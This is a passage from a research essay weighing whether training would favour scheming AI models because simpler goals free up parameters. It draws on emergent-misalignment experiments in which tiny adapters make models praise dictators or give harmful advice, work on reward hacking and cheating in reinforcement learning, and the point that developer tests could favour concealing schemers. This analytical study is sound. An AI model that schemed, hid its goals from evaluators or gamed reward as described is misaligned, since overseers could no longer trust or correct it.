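One bit per parameter was therefore a reasonable guess, though it probably slightly overstated the schemer's advantage. A goal affects a model's behavior throughout training, so the figure for 1,000 exposures seems more relevant than the one for 100.

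Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared only 100 times, a model stored a twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. At that rate, 50 bits would take about 1,000 parameters, or a billionth of a trillion-parameter model. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, junk reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3.

These experiments all measured how well models recall data. The circuits that let a pointer steer behavior may take many more parameters, but both a saint and a schemer need those circuits.

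### Is capacity scarce?

The argument from spare parameters depends on capacity being scarce, and in large language models it was probably less scarce in 2020 than it is now. Early scaling research favored very large models trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that many of these models were too big for the amount of training they got.

Since then, many developers have instead trained smaller models on far more text than would be best for the training budget alone, because smaller models cost less to run. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives this reason for the large training sets of Meta's LLaMA models. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues recommend.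 At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7 terabytes.

Capacity is clearly scarce in a model like that. Under the corrected formula, its loss from having too few parameters is more than five times its loss from having too little data. Fifty more parameters would be worth about 490,000 extra tokens of training, compared with 1,100 in the earlier example. That increase supports the argument's assumption that a network can use spare capacity, but 490,000 tokens is still only about 3 parts in 100 million of the model's training data.

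Under the formula from Videau and colleagues, scarcity matters more because extra data makes each parameter more valuable. But for a trillion-parameter model, going from 20 trillion tokens to unlimited data would raise the value of an extra parameter less than threefold on either of their two main fits.

Pruning, which means deleting parameters from a trained network, seems to show instead that a few spare parameters are worth little. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh set about 60 percent of the parameters to zero in two models of roughly 175 billion parameters each, with very little increase in loss. If a network can lose 100 billion parameters and barely get worse, it's hard to see how 50 more parameters would help it. However, both models had trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, so they were oversized in the way Hoffmann and colleagues had described. The result may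 not carry over to models trained on many more tokens per parameter.

Reducing precision is a similar test, and Allen-Zhu and Li tried it on networks they had filled with facts. Cutting each parameter to 8 bits lost nothing, but cutting it to 4 bits reduced the factual information stored from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. So those networks had fairly little spare capacity.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token, so they have far more parameters in total than they use at any moment. For storing facts, the total matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models, even though they used just 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time.

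A goal may differ from a fact here, because it has to influence what the model does on almost every token, whichever experts are active. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them for each token. If the pointer has to be among the active parameters, saving 50 parameters frees one part in a billion of them, compared with one in 20 billion of the total. If each of 32 experts needs its own copy, the saving rises to 1,600 parameters, or about one part in 600 million of the total. Both shares are larger than Carlsmith's, but still far below a millionth.

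This design also makes a schemer's extra reasoning a relatively greater disadvantage. Adding experts increases how much the model can store but adds almost no computation per token. A schemer's simpler goal would save storage, which is relatively plentiful in such a model, but its extra reasoning would use the active parameters, which are scarcer.

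## 2025 to 2026: How few parameters can redirect a trained model

Scaling laws can estimate how much a few extra parameters help a model, but not how many parameters a goal takes up. Carlsmith's figure of 50 for the difference between two goals came from counting labels in an imaginary code. Experiments on trained models come closer to measuring how much capacity a goal needs. Researchers freeze a model that has already learned a lot about the world, add a few adjustable parameters, and see how much its behaviour changes.

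### Counting the parameters in an adapter

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and has one parameter for each input-output pair, so a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

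W′ = W + γBA

A has *r* rows and B has *r* columns, where *r* is the rank. The number of trainable parameters is

*r* × (inputs + outputs).

At rank 1, the adapter for the example matrix has just 2,000 parameters. It can only add one fixed vector to the output, scaled by how far the input points in one direction.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that works on fine-tuning, applies this count to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix has about 2.7 million parameters (the company rounds this to 3 million), or roughly one for every 3,000 in the model.

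### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

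Turner, Soligo and colleagues then showed, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that a single rank-1 adapter is enough. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 6,000 financial questions with risky answers, then asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another language model scored the answers, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. Misaligned answers became much more common as soon as the model trained on the risky advice.

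The model's dimensions show how small this adapter is. Qwen2.5-14B passes 5,120 numbers from layer to layer, and the widest matrices inside its layers connect these to 13,824 others. A rank-1 adapter on one of those matrices has

5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 parameters,

which is one for every 780,000 of the model's 14.8 billion. On a square matrix with 5,120 inputs and outputs, it would have 10,240, or one in 1.4 million. Rao and colleagues also tried rank-32 adapters throughout the network, which by the same count have about 138 million parameters, and the results were similar.

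Nadaf trained the same base model on bad advice with larger adapters, following Turner and colleagues' recipe, and it gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Such rates depend a lot on the questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they also shift substantially when different judges score identical answers, and that they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Nadaf also trained the model on the code from the original experiment. It gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the security-course version, so the original contrast didn't appear.

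The effect can also depend on the length of the answers. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe advice removed the misalignment, and that the model then stayed aligned even when they went back to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A small adapter can change a model's behaviour across many subjects, but it's less clear that the change amounts to a stable new character.

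### Directions the model already has

An adapter this small may work by activating something the model has already learned. Nadaf tested this by giving the model identical responses with the speaker described once as reckless and once as cautious, so that any differences in the model's activations came from the description. He repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay along mostly the same few directions, before the model had been trained on any bad advice.

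When he added these directions to the internal values of the untouched model and increased their strength, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. A random direction of the same strength did not have this effect. He also removed the directions from the model's internal values throughout training on bad advice, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%.

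*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar "toxic persona" feature. The training documents that activate it most strongly contain quotes from morally questionable characters, and amplifying it steers the original model towards misalignment. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and news needs some representation of reckless and malicious people to predict what they will say, so a small change may be enough to make it behave like one of them.

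This fits Carlsmith's guess that turning a known concept into a goal takes almost no extra capacity. Storing one direction at each of the three layers where Nadaf intervened takes 15,360 numbers, about a millionth of the model's parameters. The goal probably takes even fewer, because the model already has the directions and only has to point to them.

But Nadaf couldn't find a compact place in the weights that held the disposition. He edited the parameters that write the directions into the model's internal values so that they could no longer write them. The same small push as before still brought the misalignment back, and when he extracted the directions again, about 97% of what he found lay inside the space he had cleared. So even when changing a few parameters is enough to cause a disposition, there may be no small set of parameters that holds it afterwards. That would make it hard to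 count the parameters a simpler goal would free.

His strongest result may also have a less interesting explanation. Removing the directions during training stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice too, so it may have left the model unable to play a reckless adviser at all.

### Thirteen parameters

Adapters can be even smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score, than in training on bad advice, where it has examples to imitate. Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and found that rank-1 adapters did as well as training the whole network.

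The company attributes this to how little information a score carries. If each attempt at a problem ends in a single reward, the kind of reinforcement learning it used learns roughly one bit per attempt. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, that makes about 320,000 bits, and even the rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts, so it could have learned at most about that many bits from its rewards.

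At 2 bits per parameter, 5.3 million bits would fill about 2.7 million parameters, less than three millionths of a trillion-parameter model. If reinforcement learning on this scale gave a model its goal, everything the rewards taught it about that goal would have to fit in that space. The limit would be higher for longer runs or for methods that learn more from each attempt, and it doesn't apply to what the model already knew.

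In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest adapter that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix only along its strongest existing directions. Each change is a mix of fixed random patterns, and training adjusts only the amount of each pattern. Many matrices share the same amounts, so 13 numbers can control a change throughout the network.

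The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, so 13 parameters are one in 586 million. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes. The headline result is 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, up from 76% before training. However, a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% and a model less than half its size at 76.0%. Measured from 88.2%, the best result with 13 parameters is a gain of only 3.6 percentage points.

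Harder tests give better evidence of how few parameters can redirect a model. Training just 13 parameters on difficult problems raised the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training the whole network raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Training 196 parameters raised the average to 53.2%, or 87% of the full network's gain.

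Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) retested the method on ten models in *How Low Can You Go*, using a somewhat different way of sharing parameters. Adapters with up to four parameters helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, they changed accuracy on the two main tests by at most 1.9 points. Much larger adapters did improve the Llama and Mistral models, so those models could improve, but apparently not along the directions this method happened to use.

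### Why 50 freed parameters are different

Thirteen parameters, one part in 586 million, raised a model's average score by almost ten percentage points. Because such a tiny share can have a large effect on reward, the size of the share alone can't show that a saving is negligible. These results suggest a serious objection to the reply from size, according to which 50 parameters in a trillion are too few to matter.

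This seems right, and it rules out the crudest version of the reply. But freed parameters would not do what the 13 parameters did. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training only changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

Kulkarni and colleagues' measurements support this. They tested Qwen2.5-7B both when it chose words partly at random and when it always chose the most likely next word.

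| | Before training | With 16 trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, words partly random | 64.9% | 79.7% |
| GSM8K, always the likeliest word | 88.0% | 88.7% |

The model could already solve 88% of the problems when it always chose the most likely next word. Training mostly reduced the errors caused by sampling words at random. This raised the reward, which was based on sampled words, but added little to what the model could do.

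Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. A French speaker who has been answering in English needs only a short request to switch, while someone who doesn't know French needs years of lessons. *Bits That Count* measures the difference by how much useful information a model absorbs in training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines this quantity as the number of bits needed to encode each batch of training data before the model has learned from it, minus the bits the finished model would need for the same data. *Bits That Count* finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach a similar score, sometimes only a few bits from one example.

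It may not matter much which parameters are trained to elicit a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between an untrained model and a fully trained one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands or tens of thousands. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) finds that rank-1 adapters throughout a 32-billion-parameter model recover 73 to 90% of what full training adds on reasoning tests.

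Small adapters do worse when a model has a lot to learn. In Thinking Machines' experiments with supervised training, low-rank adapters kept pace with full training for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained a model to follow procedures with many steps. Adapters with 13 million to 104 million parameters reached only about half the score of full training. But adding parameters didn't help, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation.

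A saint doesn't need to free any parameters to get the benefit of elicitation. Ordinary training can change the same weight matrices that an adapter changes, so both the saint and the schemer can learn to write longer solutions or make fewer careless choices. The schemer's 50 spare parameters would add to billions that training can already adjust, and Morris and colleagues found that the benefit of adjusting more parameters shrinks quickly.

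| Parameters trained | Average score | Points gained per additional parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | |
| 13 | 50.1% | 0.75 |
| 196 | 53.2% | 0.02 |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 0.00001 |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 0.0000000001 |

The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, and the first and last scores come from an earlier study. The table also measures the freedom to adjust parameters rather than storage capacity. Still, the objection relies on the second row, while a schemer's saving should be compared with the bottom row, where 50 parameters would raise the score by a few billionths of a percentage point.

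Training misses some easy improvements, so a change of goal might happen to release one. With the same four adjustable parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by 6.9 points, while a method that tried different values and tracked the results raised it by 10.3. But the additional 3.4 points were available without freeing any capacity, and a process that misses them seems too imprecise to select a model for having 50 spare parameters.

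A different goal could also change reward by changing how hard the model tries. Like the 13 numbers, a goal affects almost everything a model does, so this effect might be large. But it would not come from saved capacity, and it could easily favour the saint, as in Carlsmith's example of the person who loves stacking bricks.

### Comparing simple and complex aims

The argument from spare parameters depends on how many more parameters a complex goal needs than a simple one. These experiments mostly measure how many parameters a single change needs, which puts an upper limit on that difference but doesn't measure it. Suppose a rank-1 adapter on one matrix were enough to give a trillion-parameter model the specified goal. If that matrix had 20,000 inputs and 80,000 outputs, the adapter would have 100,000 parameters. A schemer could then save at most one ten-millionth of the model's parameters,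 and might save none.

There is some evidence that instilling a goal like "helpful, harmless, and honest" also takes few parameters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) finds that rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers, the blocks that hold most of a network's parameters, are enough for the safety training of a 14-billion-parameter model. With Qwen2.5-14B's dimensions, these adapters would have about 2.7 million parameters, 144 times as many as the single adapter that can cause misalignment. This doesn't show that safety is 144 times as complex, because the experiments used different data and different standards of success. TinyLoRA also suggests that a rank-1 adapter can be far larger than the change requires.

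No published experiment seems to have measured both the smallest adapter that gives a model a simple aim and the smallest that gives the same model a complex one. The nearest is probably *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which used adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 to train Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. As the rank rose, the model wrote insecure code more often, but broad misalignment fell almost to zero. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, the misaligned share fell from 15.8% to 3.1%.

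The paper attributes this pattern to the effective amount of training rather than to rank alone, because every rank-64 adapter fitted the training examples better than every rank-1 adapter, as if it had been trained for longer. Another possible explanation is that a small adapter has room only for a simple disposition like "be harmful", while a larger one can learn the more specific habit of writing insecure code. If that were the cause, the pattern would be some of the best evidence that scarce capacity favours simple aims.

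A cleaner test would train the same model towards two aims, to the same level of success, and shrink the adapters until each failed. If a simple aim needed 40 parameters and a complex one 60, that difference would be much more informative than knowing that both need fewer than 19,000. The aims would also have to resemble a schemer's goal, which must extend beyond the episode, whereas giving reckless advice is a broad disposition that shows up in single answers. None of these experiments shows a model scheming, and an adapter that makes a model openly praise dictators gives only indirect evidence about how many parameters a goal that the model would conceal would need.

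## 2023 to 2026: Does training pick the cheaper of two solutions?

The experiments with small adapters measured how little it takes to change a model's disposition, not which disposition training would produce if two earned nearly the same reward. The last step of the argument from spare parameters is the assumption that training would favour the disposition that leaves more capacity free. The closest experiments use small networks that can solve a task in two ways, one more efficient than the other. Training often ends with the more efficient solution, but the differences in efficiency in those experiments are far larger than any estimate of how much capacity a simpler goal frees up.

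### Memorizing and generalizing

A small network that learns sums may first memorize its examples and get almost every other sum wrong. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes starts getting them all right, which researchers call grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this happens because the general method is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights.

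They call the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit. Its efficiency is how strong its outputs are for a given parameter norm. The outputs are the scores a network gives to each possible answer, so a stronger output means more confidence. The norm is the overall size of the parameters, or the square root of the sum of their squares. Training in these experiments minimizes

total loss = error on the examples + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

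where the second term is a penalty called weight decay, and α sets its strength.

Even when a network gets every example right, the first term of the loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay shrinks them. In an invented example, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain confidence and the general circuit needs 20. Their weight decay penalties are 450α and 200α, so the network can lower its total loss by weakening the memorizing circuit and strengthening the general one.

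Memorizing takes more resources with each new example, while a general method takes the same amount however many there are. (Hubinger's claim about schemers has the same form, since he expected a more complex specified goal to require more resources from a saint but no more from a schemer.) On a small enough dataset, memorizing should therefore take fewer resources. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on every sum in a set of 12,769, then continuing to train them on only some of those sums. Below a critical number of sums, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of weight decay didn't affect the critical number.

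The results near the critical number are the most relevant to scheming, because the two circuits are about equally efficient there. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently using a mixture of both circuits. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized. Efficiency also varied with a network's random starting parameters, even among networks that used the same method. When the difference in efficiency is small, training may take extremely long to favor the more efficient circuit, and the starting parameters may matter more.

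### Is the smaller norm the cause?

Several later experiments fit this explanation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) ran ten networks at each of several weight decay settings. None grokked at 0.01 or below. All ten grokked after about 12,700 steps at 0.1 and after about 2,100 steps at 1.0. None grokked at 5.0, where the penalty was too strong. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 networks that generalized long after they memorized, and every network had a lower weight norm by the time it generalized. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks with the same design and weight decay grokked at the same norm to within a few percent.

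But a falling norm could be a result of the switch. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and reports that networks still generalized quickly when the researchers kept resetting the norm to its original value. It attributes grokking to how large each update is relative to the parameters. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm rose.

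Varma and colleagues already knew that grokking can occur without weight decay, and they called their explanation incomplete. They suspected that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. A more recent test supports their explanation when weight decay is present. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared rules for updating a network and found that some never led to grokking. Those rules maintained parameter values that didn't affect the training outputs and that weight decay would otherwise have removed. Efficiency therefore seems to influence which method the network ends up using, though it isn't a necessary influence.

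Weight decay, however, favours small parameters, while the argument about schemers concerns the number of parameters. Making parameters smaller can require using more of them. Suppose a network has to output 10 by multiplying inputs of 1 by its parameters and adding the results. It can use one parameter of 10, whose square is 100, or a hundred parameters of 0.1, whose squares add up to 1. Weight decay favours the second solution, even though it uses a hundred times as many parameters.

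Weight decay also acts directly on the parameters rather than through reward, so it is one of Carlsmith's "extra criteria". It wouldn't make a tiny saving in parameters matter either. If all the parameters in a trillion-parameter model were about the same size, setting 50 of them to zero would reduce the penalty by one part in 20 billion.

### Bad advice about medicine, or about everything

Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare two dispositions, which is closer to the question about schemers than comparing two ways of adding. In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why a model trained on bad advice about one subject becomes misaligned in general. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

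A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the same examples, but it was surprisingly hard to produce. When the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, general misalignment still appeared even when only a sixth of the data was bad. It disappeared when there were twelve good examples for every bad one, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

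The researchers had more success when they trained the model on bad medical advice while penalizing it for any change in its predictions on other subjects. This version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The researchers then compared the narrow and general versions, using a single vector added to one layer, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They scaled each version up and down to find the norm at which it best fitted the bad medical advice. The narrow version usually needed a larger norm, and its loss was higher even at its best norm. Its loss also rose faster when they added random noise to the parameters. When they continued training the narrow version without the penalty, it became generally misaligned.

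A model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than a specialist that is bad only at medicine. One explanation in the comments is that the specialist has to decide whether each question is medical. Someone who asks about jaw pain, for example, may need a doctor or a dentist. If the specialist is only 95% sure that a question is medical, it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 at most, which adds −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to its loss at that point. The generalist doesn't have to make this distinction. This explanation is a guess, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the reason for such broad generalization contested.

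A commenter also noted that the comparison favours the general version, because the narrow one was trained with an additional penalty, and such penalties tend to make a model fit its main task worse. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model returned to the general version, although training could have kept the narrow one. This answers much of the objection. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found similar results without a penalty. They tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one subject, and none produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

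This is good evidence that efficiency can help determine which disposition training produces. It's weaker evidence for the argument from spare parameters, partly because the general version had a smaller norm and a lower loss, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The narrow and general adapters of each type also had the same number of parameters.

The difference in loss was probably far larger than a simpler goal could produce. Under the corrected scaling law, a millionth more parameters would lower a trillion-parameter model's loss by about 0.00000001 per token. The specialist's 5% doubt about a question raises the loss by about five million times as much. Even if only one token in a hundred depended on that doubt, the average difference per token would still be tens of thousands of times the gain from the extra parameters.

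Neither version was a schemer. If the explanation about doubt is right, training favoured the general version because its behaviour depended on fewer conditions. A schemer adds a condition, since it cooperates only until it has a real chance of power. That condition might be no disadvantage in training if such a chance never seemed to arise, but it's hard to see how it would help.

### How many steps would a tiny advantage need?

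A simple calculation gives a sense of how large a difference in reward has to be. Suppose a model sometimes reasons in one way and sometimes in another, and that training changes the odds between them according to

odds after *t* steps = starting odds × exp(*k* × *a* × *t*)

where *a* is the difference in average reward and *k* is how strongly training responds to it. This is an illustration, and real training is less orderly.

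Measurements by Tan and colleagues suggest that a model with a millionth more parameters would solve about one more problem in ten million, so *a* is 0.0000001. If *k* is 1, which is generous, reasoning that always succeeded would need just seven steps to reach odds of a thousand to one over reasoning that always failed.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of realistic length, with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If each step used 4,096 attempts, as in a later stage of the same model's training, the run had about 24,000 steps.

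| Difference in reward | Steps to double the odds | Change in the odds after 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | Over 10^100-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 11-fold |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 0.24% |
| 1 in 280 billion | 190 billion | 0.000009% |

The last row is the estimated value of 50 parameters in a trillion. Even with the larger saving in the row above, doubling the odds would take almost 300 runs of this length.

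Random variation makes this even harder, as in the earlier estimate of how long small pushes take to add up. If each kind of reasoning appears in 50 million attempts and succeeds about half the time, chance differences in their success rates would typically be a thousand times as large as the advantage. Shrinking those differences to the size of the advantage would take about 100 trillion attempts in total. A larger *k* doesn't help, because it also amplifies the noise.

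Reflection AI tested a more detailed formula of this kind on real models. If π is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, and *g* is its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations, then

change in log odds per step = 2*c* × *g* × π × (1 − π)

where *c* is a constant that the company fitted on one run. A related formula for reward predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best reward the starting model could reach in several tries, managed 0.46. In the formula for behaviours, anything with an advantage near zero stays as common as it was when reinforcement learning began. Rare behaviours also change slowly. One that appears in a millionth of attempts responds to the same advantage 250,000 times more slowly than one that appears in half.

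### When simplicity outweighs reward

If reward barely distinguishes two models, a direct preference for simple solutions could decide between them. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, worked out this trade-off for an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the parameters. They measure a solution's complexity by how quickly the supply of nearby settings runs out as one insists on performance closer to the best in that neighbourhood. A simpler solution that earns less reward stays ahead until the number of episodes, *n*, satisfies

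*n* / log *n* = difference in complexity / difference in reward.

If the complexity difference were 25, an invented figure, a reward difference of 1 in 10,000 would outweigh it after about 4 million episodes. A reward difference of 1 in 10 million would take about 5.6 billion episodes, far more than the 100 million attempts in Reflection AI's run. In this theory, a schemer that was simpler overall could therefore stay ahead for a whole run even if its extra reasoning slightly lowered its reward.

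That would support the argument from a direct preference for simplicity, not the one from spare parameters, and only if the whole schemer, including its extra reasoning, were simpler. Elliott and colleagues also say that how their idealized learner relates to SGD is an open problem.

They compared the theory with a real network, which learned to move a mouse to cheese on a small grid. As predicted, the network moved from simple strategies that missed some of the reward to more complex ones that earned more. After it learned to take the mouse straight to the cheese, its estimated complexity gradually fell in every run, though its behaviour hardly changed. This is small-scale but fairly direct evidence that training can move towards a simpler way of doing the same thing.

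### Training moves in small steps

SGD only makes small changes that improve the current model's score, so it never compares a finished schemer with a finished aligned model. This is a particular problem for the argument from spare parameters, because the goal has to shrink before the freed parameters can learn something useful. Until they do, the smaller goal brings almost no benefit, except perhaps slightly less interference between features, so the first steps towards it may not improve the score. This was less of a problem for the narrow medical adviser, because each small step towards general misalignment apparently reduced its loss.

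Reinforcement learning is also limited to strengthening what the model actually tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to learn to switch to a new action after failing. Whether they learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success with the new action. The agents kept their old habits when this number was well below a threshold and learned the new action when it was well above, while near the threshold the outcome depended on chance.

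Training comes closest to comparing two patterns directly when the model already contains both. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model to answer as either of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels.

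Alice's advantage on those questions was close to the largest possible. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of this process, any pattern with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Even a tiny advantage therefore wins eventually, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes. Among patterns with equal reward, whichever starts out more common keeps extending its lead.

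Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how strong this head start can be. In one simulation, honest work earns a reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, and switches to cheating only after much more training. When each update uses a small random sample, the first few draws can determine whether the model learns honest work or cheating within a run. Geodesic warns that real language models may not behave this way. If they do, a starting preference for honest work can outweigh cheating's 25% higher reward for a long time.

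In Geodesic's model, each update strengthens a pattern in proportion to how common it is and how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two patterns both earn 0.1 more than average, and the model uses one in 41% of attempts and the other in 40%. The one-point lead shifts the log odds toward the more common pattern by 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, per step. An extra reward of 0.0000001 for the less common pattern would shift them back by 0.00000004, or 1/25,000 as much.

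### What selection leaves to priors

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines selection by reward with such starting preferences. In this model, a motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce it. The post calls this extent the motivation's fitness, and groups most other influences under "implicit priors". In the model's basic version, schemers, reward-seekers and a well-tuned patchwork of motives are all maximally fit because they can all earn the highest reward, so which of them training produces depends on the priors.

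One of these priors is a preference for motivations that take fewer parameters to represent. Others include a preference for less reasoning, the number of goals that would lead to scheming, and habits from imitating human text. The post doesn't estimate how strong any of them are.

It also predicts that training won't eliminate every motivation that earns slightly less than the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. If training misses gains like these, it is unlikely to reject a model over one problem in ten million.

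Developers' tests could easily have a larger effect. Developers might offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts. A model that wants reward for its own sake would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that wants to be deployed would refuse. According to the post, such tests could favour competent schemers. This effect doesn't depend on how compact their goals are.

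*Physics of RL* turns part of this account into equations. It compares reasoning about reward with habits suited to particular tasks, and gives each a starting skill and a speed of improvement. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win because it starts with higher skill and the habits catch up too slowly, or because its skill improves much faster. The paper assumes that both could eventually reach a perfect score, so a small early difference in reward may vanish before it has much effect.

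These equations include no penalty for using capacity. A commenter suggested adding one, arguing that separate skills for every environment take up a lot of capacity and that reasoning about reward might achieve the same performance with less. The equations would then include something close to the argument from spare parameters. But, as with the capacity saved by a single general motive, a model that wanted reward for its own sake would benefit as much as a schemer.
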